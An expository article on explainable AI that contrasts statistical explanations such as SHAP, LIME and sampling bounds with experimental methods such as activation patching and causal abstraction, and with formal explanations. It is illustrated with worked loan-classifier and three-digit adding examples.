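# Formal and structural explanations of machine learning systems compared with statistical ones

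## What there is to explain in a trained model

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To predict who will repay a loan, a bank collects the records of past borrowers and runs an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's predictions match those records well. The finished program may predict accurately, but its developers may be unable to explain in ordinary terms how it turns an application into a decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that works on this problem.

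Some researchers explain a trained model by running it on many inputs and summarising the results. Others experiment on its internal parts, or derive its behaviour mathematically, either from the model itself or from the data and algorithm used to train it. They disagree about what conclusions each method supports.

### From data to model

In the bank's case, each past borrower supplies an input, made up of features such as income and age, and a label, which records whether the borrower repaid. These records come from a data distribution, a probability law over inputs or over inputs together with their labels. The distribution determines how common each combination of features is and, if it includes labels, how often people with that combination repay. Nobody knows the distribution itself, so the bank relies on a training set, a finite sample from it, and hopes to predict well for applicants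 outside the sample.

The training algorithm starts with more or less arbitrary values for the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training set. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, and the model is a function that gives an output for every possible input. Many models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple units to produce an output. The numbers these units produce are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one applicant to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a common picture in which the weights implement an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step to produce an output.

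The developer, at least, can inspect almost all of this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a researcher can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Of the ingredients it lists, only the data distribution remains unknown, however closely anyone looks at the model.

Much of the field's work produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) separates three procedures: training turns a data set and settings into a model, prediction turns the model and an input into an output, and explanation turns the model, the input and the output into an account of that output. Two explanation procedures can therefore give different accounts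 of the same prediction. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such models where they are feasible, but nobody knows how to build a large language model of that sort, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

### Four questions that share a name

The local question is why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example "Why did my loan get rejected?" A regulator is more likely to ask the global question of what the function does in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference with a model that predicts outcomes for critical care patients. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each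 patient.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, without strong assumptions about a function, even many local explanations need not add up to a global one. For instance, if we know only that the function is differentiable, a counterfactual explanation (a nearby input with a different output) is not informative about how the function behaves. It also includes the conjecture that only functions that are already simple have useful local explanations at every point.

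Another question is why training produced this function. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) gives the example of a bank's detector for suspicious transactions. An investigator can ask which factors led the detector to flag a particular payment. She can also ask how it came to rely on features that look unimportant. To answer the second question, she has to examine the training data and the training algorithm, because even the full set of weights would show only that the detector relies on those features, not how it came to do so. Simon and colleagues note that researchers who study the internals of networks have mostly described the mechanisms the networks learned, and that there is still plenty of room for work on how and why those mechanisms formed.

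Scientists usually want to know instead what the function reveals about the world. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher studying how language and mathematical skills are related in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line and finds that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. That slope estimates how the two skills are related among students. She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the features in her data. The mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but individual weights are now very hard to match to facts about students. She can still learn about students by analysing the network as a whole, though without further assumptions she learns only about associations, not causes.

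Which question matters depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a system that assesses loan risk. The teller who types in applications needs to know which outputs follow from which inputs, and a developer needs to know how the system produces those outputs. Applicants and regulators ask why it produces them, and in Zednik's view the answer lies largely in the regularities of the environment that the model's behaviour tracks, rather than in the model itself. Haufe and colleagues likewise hold that no single explanation can serve a developer, a physician and a regulator.

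Explainability papers seldom formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 of them from three leading machine learning conferences. By its classification, 77 percent proposed a new method and 11 percent contained any such definition. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them, but the gap is large enough to remain even with considerable error.

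### On average, for some input, for every input

Even answers to the same question can make claims of very different strength. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a function of three yes-or-no features, small enough to write out in full. Recast as a loan classifier, the function approves anyone with both a steady job and savings, and anyone with a guarantor (a person who promises to pay if the borrower cannot).

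| Steady job | Savings | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

An applicant with a steady job, no savings and no guarantor gets a refusal. Here are three true statements about it:

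- If all eight combinations are equally common, 75 percent of applicants with savings get approval, against 50 percent of those without.
- Some applicant who differs from this one only in having savings gets approval.
- Every applicant with neither savings nor a guarantor gets a refusal.

All of them mention savings, and in conversation any of them would pass as the reason for the refusal. They need quite different evidence.

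One can estimate the average decision, here an overall approval rate of 62.5 percent, from a sample without looking inside the model. With 1,000 random applicants, the estimate falls within about three percentage points of the true rate 95 percent of the time. But the rate depends on the data distribution as well as the model. If only one applicant in ten had a guarantor, while half still had jobs, half still had savings, and all three features were independent, the same model would approve 32.5 percent of applicants.

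A claim that some input has a given property needs only one case to prove it, here the seventh row of the table. Finding that case may take a long search, and a search that finds none doesn't rule one out unless it covered every input. The case also doesn't show what happens to similar inputs. If our applicant builds up savings but loses her job in the meantime, she falls in the third row and is refused again.

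People easily generalize from an explanation of one input to other inputs nearby. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank turns her down and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She can save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and she would probably also assume that an even larger balance could do no harm. Those are claims about every input in a whole region, but the bank has told her about only one point in it. Her assumptions may be correct, but as Günther and colleagues point out, she can't tell from the explanation alone whether the bank's model is well behaved around that point.

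A claim about every input is the hardest to support, because one exception refutes it and no number of successes in a sample can prove it. If the third statement failed for one applicant in a million, a test on 1,000 random applicants would find no exceptions 99.9 percent of the time. Checking every case works for the toy classifier, where fixing savings and guarantor leaves two rows. With thirty yes-or-no features, fixing the same two would leave more than 268 million rows, and with features such as income the number may be infinite.

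The other way is to argue from the rule. Without savings, "job and savings" is false, and without a guarantor, the other route to approval is closed too, so the decision is a refusal whatever else is on the form. The argument stays the same length even if the form has twenty-seven more questions that the rule ignores. But it requires the exact rule, which is easy to state here and hard to state for a network with millions of weights. Ignatiev and colleagues build on logic-based definitions of two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation names features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, while a contrastive explanation names features that can be changed to alter the prediction.

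### Statistical, experimental, formal and structural explanation

A statistical explanation summarises a model's behaviour in a few numbers, usually averages over a data distribution. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats post-hoc explanations as statistics of a function. On this view, SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring the importance of features, give statistical explanations.

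An experimental explanation rests on interventions, in which a researcher sets an input or an internal activation to a chosen value and observes the effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe methods that intervene on neurons, layers or larger parts of a network and score each by how much the output changes.

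A formal explanation is a conclusion derived from an exact description of the model, and it holds for every input the description covers. The argument about savings and guarantors is a very small example.

A structural explanation derives what the model does from regularities in the data and the training algorithm. For example, if nearly all past borrowers with a guarantor repaid, and the algorithm favours simple rules that fit the records, these two facts would begin to explain why the model approves any applicant with a guarantor.

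The labels "formal," "structural" and "statistical" describe what a conclusion rests on, not the tools used to reach it. Running the loan classifier on all eight rows is only measurement, but it still establishes a claim about every input. A structural explanation can be as mathematical as a formal one, but it starts from the data and the algorithm, so unlike a derivation from the finished weights, it can address why training produced the function.

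For a medical model, the choice between these affects patients. Suppose a hospital wants to check a network that predicts death in intensive care. Good average accuracy on past patients is a reason to expect good accuracy on similar ones, but the network could still give absurd outputs for a rare combination of conditions missing from the test set. To rule those out, the hospital needs a claim about every input. An experiment might show that entering a different medication lowers the predicted risk, but Haufe and colleagues warn that a change in the model's output need not mean a change in the patient's prospects. A proof may not be enough either, since a model can provably follow a rule that is bad medicine. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) worry most about importance scores that come without guarantees and mislead the people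 who have to decide. Current practice offers little protection against that. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 44.1 percent reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 percent had either not evaluated whether theirs was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was.

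## Explanations as statistics of the learned function

Practitioners may not know how to check an explanation because nobody has settled what it is supposed to measure. Bordt and colleagues take this view and suggest learning from statistics. Nobody can take in a data set with a million rows, so a statistician summarizes it with a mean, a correlation or a p-value, chosen to answer some question about the data. A trained model is also too big to take in. SHAP, LIME and the other post-hoc methods likewise summarize the learned function with a few numbers and discard nearly everything else.

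Formally, a statistic of a function is a rule $F$ that takes a function $f$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and possibly one particular input $x$, and returns a short list of numbers $F(f, \mathcal{D}, x)$. This definition covers SHAP and LIME, as well as a model's error rate on new data, its slope at a point, the gap between its approval rates for men and women, and the nearest input that gets a different output. It also covers useless quantities, such as the product of a model's outputs at three arbitrary inputs, so being a statistic is not enough to make a quantity useful.

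### When a statistic has an interpretation

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. The error rate has an interpretation because a low error rate means the model will probably get the next case right. A counterfactual explanation also has one, because it shows what would need to change for one input to get a different prediction.

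Nobody can prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, since the concept is informal, but two kinds of argument come close. One is convergence, where several attempts to formalize the concept turn out to be equivalent. Turing, Church and Gödel worked with very different definitions of computability, but all of them define the same set of functions. The other is derivation, where one lists the properties that any acceptable formalization must have, then proves that only one formula has them all. An example is Cox's theorem, which is used to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

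Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME could in principle gain an interpretation in either way. SHAP has a uniqueness theorem, which looks like the sort of derivation that Bordt and colleagues ask for.

### SHAP, with numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players. A set $S$ of features is worth $v(S)$, the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep the values in the input and the rest vary. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

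$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is fixed in addition to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP score is therefore the average of this change over all orderings.

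Suppose a bank computes a credit score as 10, plus 0.4 times income in thousands of dollars, plus 2 times years in the current job. The two features are independent, with averages of $50,000 and 5 years, so the average score is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and 2 years in her job scores 10 + 24 + 4 = 38.

| Order of fixing | Expected score at each step | Move from income | Move from years in job |
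|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then years | 40, 44, 38 | +4 | −6 |
| Years, then income | 40, 34, 38 | +4 | −6 |

Her SHAP scores are +4 for income and −6 for years in the job. For any linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. The scores add up to the gap between her output and the average output, here −2. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant term, here 10, as the starting point, but the sum only works from the average, 40.)

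These numbers are easy to misread because they compare the applicant with the average. The model adds points for every extra year in a job, but her two years score −6 because the average applicant has five. If the average were one year, the same two years would score +2, with no change in the model or the applicant.

When features are correlated, "the rest vary" can mean two things. A simpler score might be 10 plus 0.4 times income, on a form that also asks for income tax paid. The model ignores the tax, but anyone who knew it could work out the income exactly. Our applicant scores 34 against an average of 30. If the other features vary as they do in the whole population (the marginal version), income gets +4 and tax gets 0. If they vary only as they do among people who share the fixed values (the conditional version), either feature alone is enough to work out her score, so each gets +2.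 The marginal version shows which inputs the function uses, and the conditional version shows which facts about her would help someone predict its output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026), the most commonly used software now computes the marginal version.

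That ambiguity limits what the uniqueness theorem can establish. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum has three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, which defines the quantity being divided, so it can't establish whether the tax field was "important."

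### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take another route. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Remove parts at random to make many variants of the input.
3. Run the model on every variant.
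4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The user chooses the distance measure and the width $\sigma$.
5. Select a small number of parts and fit a linear model to the outputs, counting the heavier variants more. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A LIME score is a slope in a linear approximation of the model over a neighbourhood of the input, and someone has to choose the size of that neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even within the neighbourhood.

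A good example of LIME's use involves a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host," which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to "Atheism." The word count confirmed a suspicion raised by the LIME result, which seems a sensible way to use a statistic whose exact meaning is in doubt. It's much riskier to treat a LIME result that shows no such flaw as evidence that the model has none.

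### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

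Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models trained on four data sets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top eleven words. On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel) had a correlation of 0.001. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86 percent of the responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) shows that methods still disagree. In the credit-risk model it examines, SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranks first is eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

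Bordt and colleagues think attribution methods are not converging on one concept of importance, because methods that all formalized the same concept would give the same answer, and these don't. A better method is unlikely to end the dispute, since impossibility theorems show that no attribution method can meet every reasonable demand.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreement between explanations to choices built into the methods rather than to the model. Methods differ in what they take an absent feature to mean, what they compare the input with, which path they follow between the two, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity they pass back through a network's layers. On this view, the question of which explanation is correct is usually badly posed. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account rather well. On tabular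 data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and consistently disagreed with methods built on other formulas.

The reply weakens the argument from divergence. Divergence shows that the methods can't all capture importance, but each may still have a clear meaning, as marginal SHAP does on a linear model. Still, a rejected applicant who asks which features mattered has not chosen a reference point or a neighbourhood. Someone has to connect her question to one of the formulas, and papers that propose new methods rarely do this.

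People add their own interpretations to attribution scores. Bordt and colleagues collect examples, such as taking a zero score to mean that a feature is irrelevant to the prediction, or taking attributions to reveal causes in the real world. SHAP can give a zero score to a relevant feature in some small decision trees, and a feature unrelated to the outcome can get a large score because it cancels noise in another feature.

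### What a clean sample establishes

Statistics with a clear interpretation can support strong conclusions about a model even when nobody understands how it works. Suppose a bank draws 3,000 applications at random from the population it serves, runs its model on them, and finds no decision that breaks its lending rules. The bank can then put an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how often the model breaks those rules in that population.

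If the true failure rate is $p$, one random test passes with probability $1 - p$, and 3,000 independent tests all pass with probability $(1 - p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998,$$

or just under 0.1 percent. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so the bank can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The same calculation gives a bound of roughly $3/n$ for $n$ clean tests. It makes no difference whether the model has ten weights or a trillion. The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is. Reading it as a 95 percent probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.1 percent would be one of the classic mistakes that Bordt and colleagues cite from applied statistics.

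The bound limits the failure rate across one population, but it doesn't show whether the model is right about any particular rare input. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 is paid in a foreign currency and has a guarantor abroad, and the model gets every such applicant wrong. Those errors add only 0.001 percentage points to the failure rate, and there is a 97 percent chance that the 3,000 tests include no such applicant, so a clean test record gives these applicants no assurance.

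Now the bank opens a branch in a border town where one applicant in ten fits that description. The model's failure rate there is at least 10 percent, though the earlier bound is still correct for the original population. To apply the bound in the new town, the bank would need an assumption about how the two populations differ. If it knew that no kind of application was more than five times as common there, failures could be at most five times as common too, and the bound would become 0.5 percent. Even in the original population, lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

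### Choosing the statistic to fit the question

Bordt and colleagues mainly advise asking which specific questions a given model or statistic can answer, instead of whether a model is "interpretable". They illustrate this with generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The curves show how a prediction would change if an input changed, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use, because that also depends on who applies.

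They recommend answering such questions by measuring the property itself. For example, a model might ignore sex and approve anyone with a guarantor, in a town where 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have one. The marginal SHAP score for sex is zero for every applicant, yet the model approves men 1.5 times as often as women. Comparing the two approval rates reveals this gap. An explanation may then help an engineer find the source of the gap, but it is a poor way to detect it. The same applies to robustness, which also has its own measures.

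They doubt that any single statistic will ever formalize a concept as broad as trust, which appears in the title of the LIME paper. They also do not expect benchmarks to supply the missing interpretations. Nobody would benchmark the mean against the median on sample distributions to find out which is the better summary, because what matters is knowing what each one measures.

They also expect explanations other than counterfactuals to be useful mainly to experts, because people need training to read a p-value and SHAP is at least as complicated. This is the hardest part of the position to accept, since many of the people who ask for explanations are patients and loan applicants. The main alternative they discuss is that a model's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour, but they consider that resemblance superficial.

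### Error bars on explanations

Explanation methods mostly output numbers without the uncertainty estimates that statisticians report. Klein, El-Assady and Jäger (2022), in *From Correlation to Causation*, proposed treating these methods as statistical tools for testing hypotheses. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, sketches a procedure of defining the explanation as an expected value, such as the average change in output when a feature is perturbed, proving that the estimate converges to it, and resampling the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. Newer work applies similar ideas to SHAP and LIME, but the error bars in different papers show uncertainty about quite different quantities.

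Some of the uncertainty comes from random sampling in LIME and the sampling version of SHAP, which makes two runs on the same model and input give different scores. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the classifier fixed, replaced exact ages with age bands, and compared the resulting change in the explanations with their ordinary variation between runs. The change in age's SHAP score exceeded this variation in all six conditions, while the change in LIME's raw score did so in only two. Without repeated runs, a researcher could have mistaken the other four LIME results for real effects. Between 45 and 94 percent of cases had a large SHAP change with no change in the predicted class. The overall ranking of features barely changed, so these changes matter more to readers who need individual scores than to those who need only the ranking.

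The choice of model is another source of uncertainty. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same prediction, across 20 data sets. In 76.8 percent of them, the models differed on at least one of their top three SHAP features. More sampling can't remove this disagreement, because the models are different functions and their scores can differ even when computed exactly. An analyst can retrain on resampled data and report the spread of the scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses this method to check the intervals it attaches to scores.

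Whitehouse and colleagues instead construct a confidence interval for how much a feature matters to the outcome in the world. Their target is the mean absolute (or mean squared) SHAP score of the true regression function, which gives the average outcome among people with given features. Simply averaging the scores of a fitted model doesn't work, because the model's errors bias the average directly, and ordinary confidence intervals would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than is generally possible. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the leading part of the bias, so the interval is valid when the errors shrink at attainable rates. A bank could use this interval to learn about its borrowers, but not about how its own model treats them.

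These intervals all show how precise an estimated score is, but they don't give an interpretation to a score that lacks one.

### Statistics of a network's activations

Bordt and colleagues extend their view to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Researchers train probes, which are simple models that predict a property such as sentiment from a network's activations. They also train sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Both methods summarize a large data set of activations, so they count as statistics if the definition allows a statistic to depend on the network's weights and not only on the function the network computes. SHAP applies one fixed formula to every model, whereas mechanistic researchers look for whichever statistic helps explain the particular model they are studying. As with SHAP,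 they then have to work out what the statistic means.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replies directly to this view, accepting it for claims about what one can observe in a network. But it argues that many claims in the field have the form "this component implements this step," and that testing those requires interventions and a causal model. The disagreement is partly about words. The average change in output when a researcher overwrites an activation is also a number computed from the weights and a data distribution, so it fits the definition of a statistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) takes this average effect over inputs as the quantity to estimate, and repeats the whole analysis on 100 resampled data sets to see how stable the results are.

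The objection is stronger against conclusions drawn from observation alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment with nontrivial accuracy, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. Error bars would not reveal the problem, because the probe's accuracy may be real. That accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network computes or uses it. Comparing a trained network with a random one helps show what training added. To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output.

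## Experiments on the inside of a network

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability think that explaining a network consists of running experiments on it, in which they change an activation and observe the output. For them, an explanation is a causal claim that some part of the network has a particular function. They test the claim by changing only that part and checking whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

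Networks suit such experiments much better than brains do. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons, and they can't return the brain to exactly the same state to try something else. With a network, a researcher can read every activation, set any of them to any value, and repeat the run as often as she likes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that unobserved causes, a standard obstacle to causal inference, don't arise here. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call mechanistic interpretability a "strange science" because it uses a naturalist's methods on purely mathematical objects.

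*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that a network's weights and operations already give a complete causal account of it, but one that nobody can follow. To understand the network, people need a much simpler algorithm, in terms they understand, and evidence that the network works that way.

### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. A neural network already has this form because its activations are the variables and its weights supply the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a distribution over inputs, such as arithmetic prompts. This distribution fixes the behaviour to explain and is the only source of randomness in the model.

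Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose we build one by hand, with two internal locations:

$$A = x + y, \qquad B = z, \qquad \text{output} = A + B.$$

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). If we set $A$ to 5, it outputs 5 + 3 = 8, and $x$ and $y$ no longer affect the output.

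Suppose a researcher can run this network but doesn't know how it works. In a trained network, $A$ would be a long list of numbers that somehow encodes the sum, so she couldn't read the sum off. She would have to find out by experiment what $A$ does.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

The crudest experiment is ablation, which destroys whatever a location contains. Researchers set its activation to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs, with noise, or with its value from another input. Setting $A$ to zero on the input (1, 2, 3) lowers the output from 6 to 3. This wrong answer shows that the output depends on $A$, but $A$ could be computing many different things and ablating it would still produce a wrong answer. Ablation can also miss a location that matters. On the input (0, 0, 3), $A$ is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

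Activation patching replaces the contents of a location instead of destroying them:

1. Run the network on a base input, here (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on a source input, here (4, 6, 8), which gives 18, and save the activation at $A$.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite $A$ with the saved activation.

The output is now 10 + 3 = 13. Changing the whole input raises the output by 12, and changing only $A$ raises it by 7, so 7 of the 12 points pass through $A$. Researchers call this causal mediation analysis. It measures how much of an effect passes through a location, but doesn't by itself show what the location represents.

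To settle that, the researcher writes down an algorithm and performs the same swap on it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention and propose to use the term interchangeably with activation patching. If she thinks $A$ holds $x + y$, her algorithm computes a running total $R = x + y$ and then adds $z$. Taking $R$ from the source and $z$ from the base gives a definite prediction, which she can compare with the network's output. Other ideas about $A$ give other predictions:

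| What $A$ holds | Prediction with source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 18 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the source (4, 5, 6) to show how the swap works. It would be a weak test, because each digit rises by 3 and the hypotheses for all three two-digit sums therefore predict 12. With the source (4, 6, 8), all five hypotheses predict different totals. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses much like these in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers. At each layer, the candidates are that the network has summed nothing yet, one of the three pairs, or all three numbers.

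### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction makes precise what a successful set of such tests would establish. It starts from an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The alignment may ignore the rest of the network. Write $f_i$ for the state of the network after an intervention $i$, $\tau$ for the translation of states, and $\omega(i)$ for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $g$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if

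$$\tau(f_i) = g_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

For the adding network, a researcher could check this completely. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so each location has a million pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair at both $A$ and $B$, the experiments amount to a proof. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues run this kind of check on a small network they built by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. The algorithm and the network agree on all of the more than 500,000 possible interventions.

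A trained network is harder, partly because it usually spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers then look for a rotation of the activations that gives the variable its own coordinates. They rotate the activations, swap those coordinates, and rotate back. With a learned rotation, the same algorithm also fits a network trained on the shapes task, although the algorithm is not apparent from the network's weights.

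Large networks have far too many inputs for a complete check, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_{A \leftarrow s}(b) = g_{R \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Here $f_{A \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base input $b$ when $A$ takes its value from the source input $s$, and $g_{R \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when $R$ takes its value from $s$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the average is over pairs of inputs.

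IIA depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. With random digits, the false hypothesis that $A$ holds $y + z$ still scores 6.7 percent, because $x$ and $z$ sometimes change by the same amount. Chance agreement is far more common in a task with only two possible answers.

IIA is also weaker than the definition of abstraction it stands in for. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the algorithm's final output and ignores its other variables. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports the proposed match on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish an abstraction.

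Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied interchange interventions to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one built on BERT was right 88 percent of the time and partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct answers. The other, a simpler network, was right 46 percent of the time and showed no such structure. This difference is what one would hope to find, but comparing two networks that both do the task well would be a harder test.

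### A prediction that neither run would suggest

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used swaps to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It answers "coffee."

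They hypothesized that the model first works out a pointer, roughly "the second drink mentioned," and only later uses it to look up the word "coffee," rather than carrying the word through all its layers. To test this, they took a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea" and the pointer is "the first drink mentioned." They then copied the activation at the last position of the second story's prompt into the run on the first story.

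If that activation contains the answer itself, the model should now say "tea." If it contains the pointer, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer," which is the wrong answer to both questions. Copying the activation at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced the "beer" type of answer, while copying it beyond layer 56 produced the second story's answer in all 80 cases. The lookup therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

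The "beer" result is strong evidence because the obvious alternatives don't predict it. Damage to the network might produce any sort of error, and an activation that simply stored the answer would have produced "tea." The result is limited, though, because the 80 cases all follow the same template, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they learned only about how the model succeeds on such stories.

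Researchers can also construct an activation instead of copying one. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximate a network's activations with a formula that combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer," they edit the activation so that "clever" moves from the subject to the object. The network then behaves as though the lawyer were the clever one.

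### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability has a similar problem, since even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like any other quantity inferred from data.

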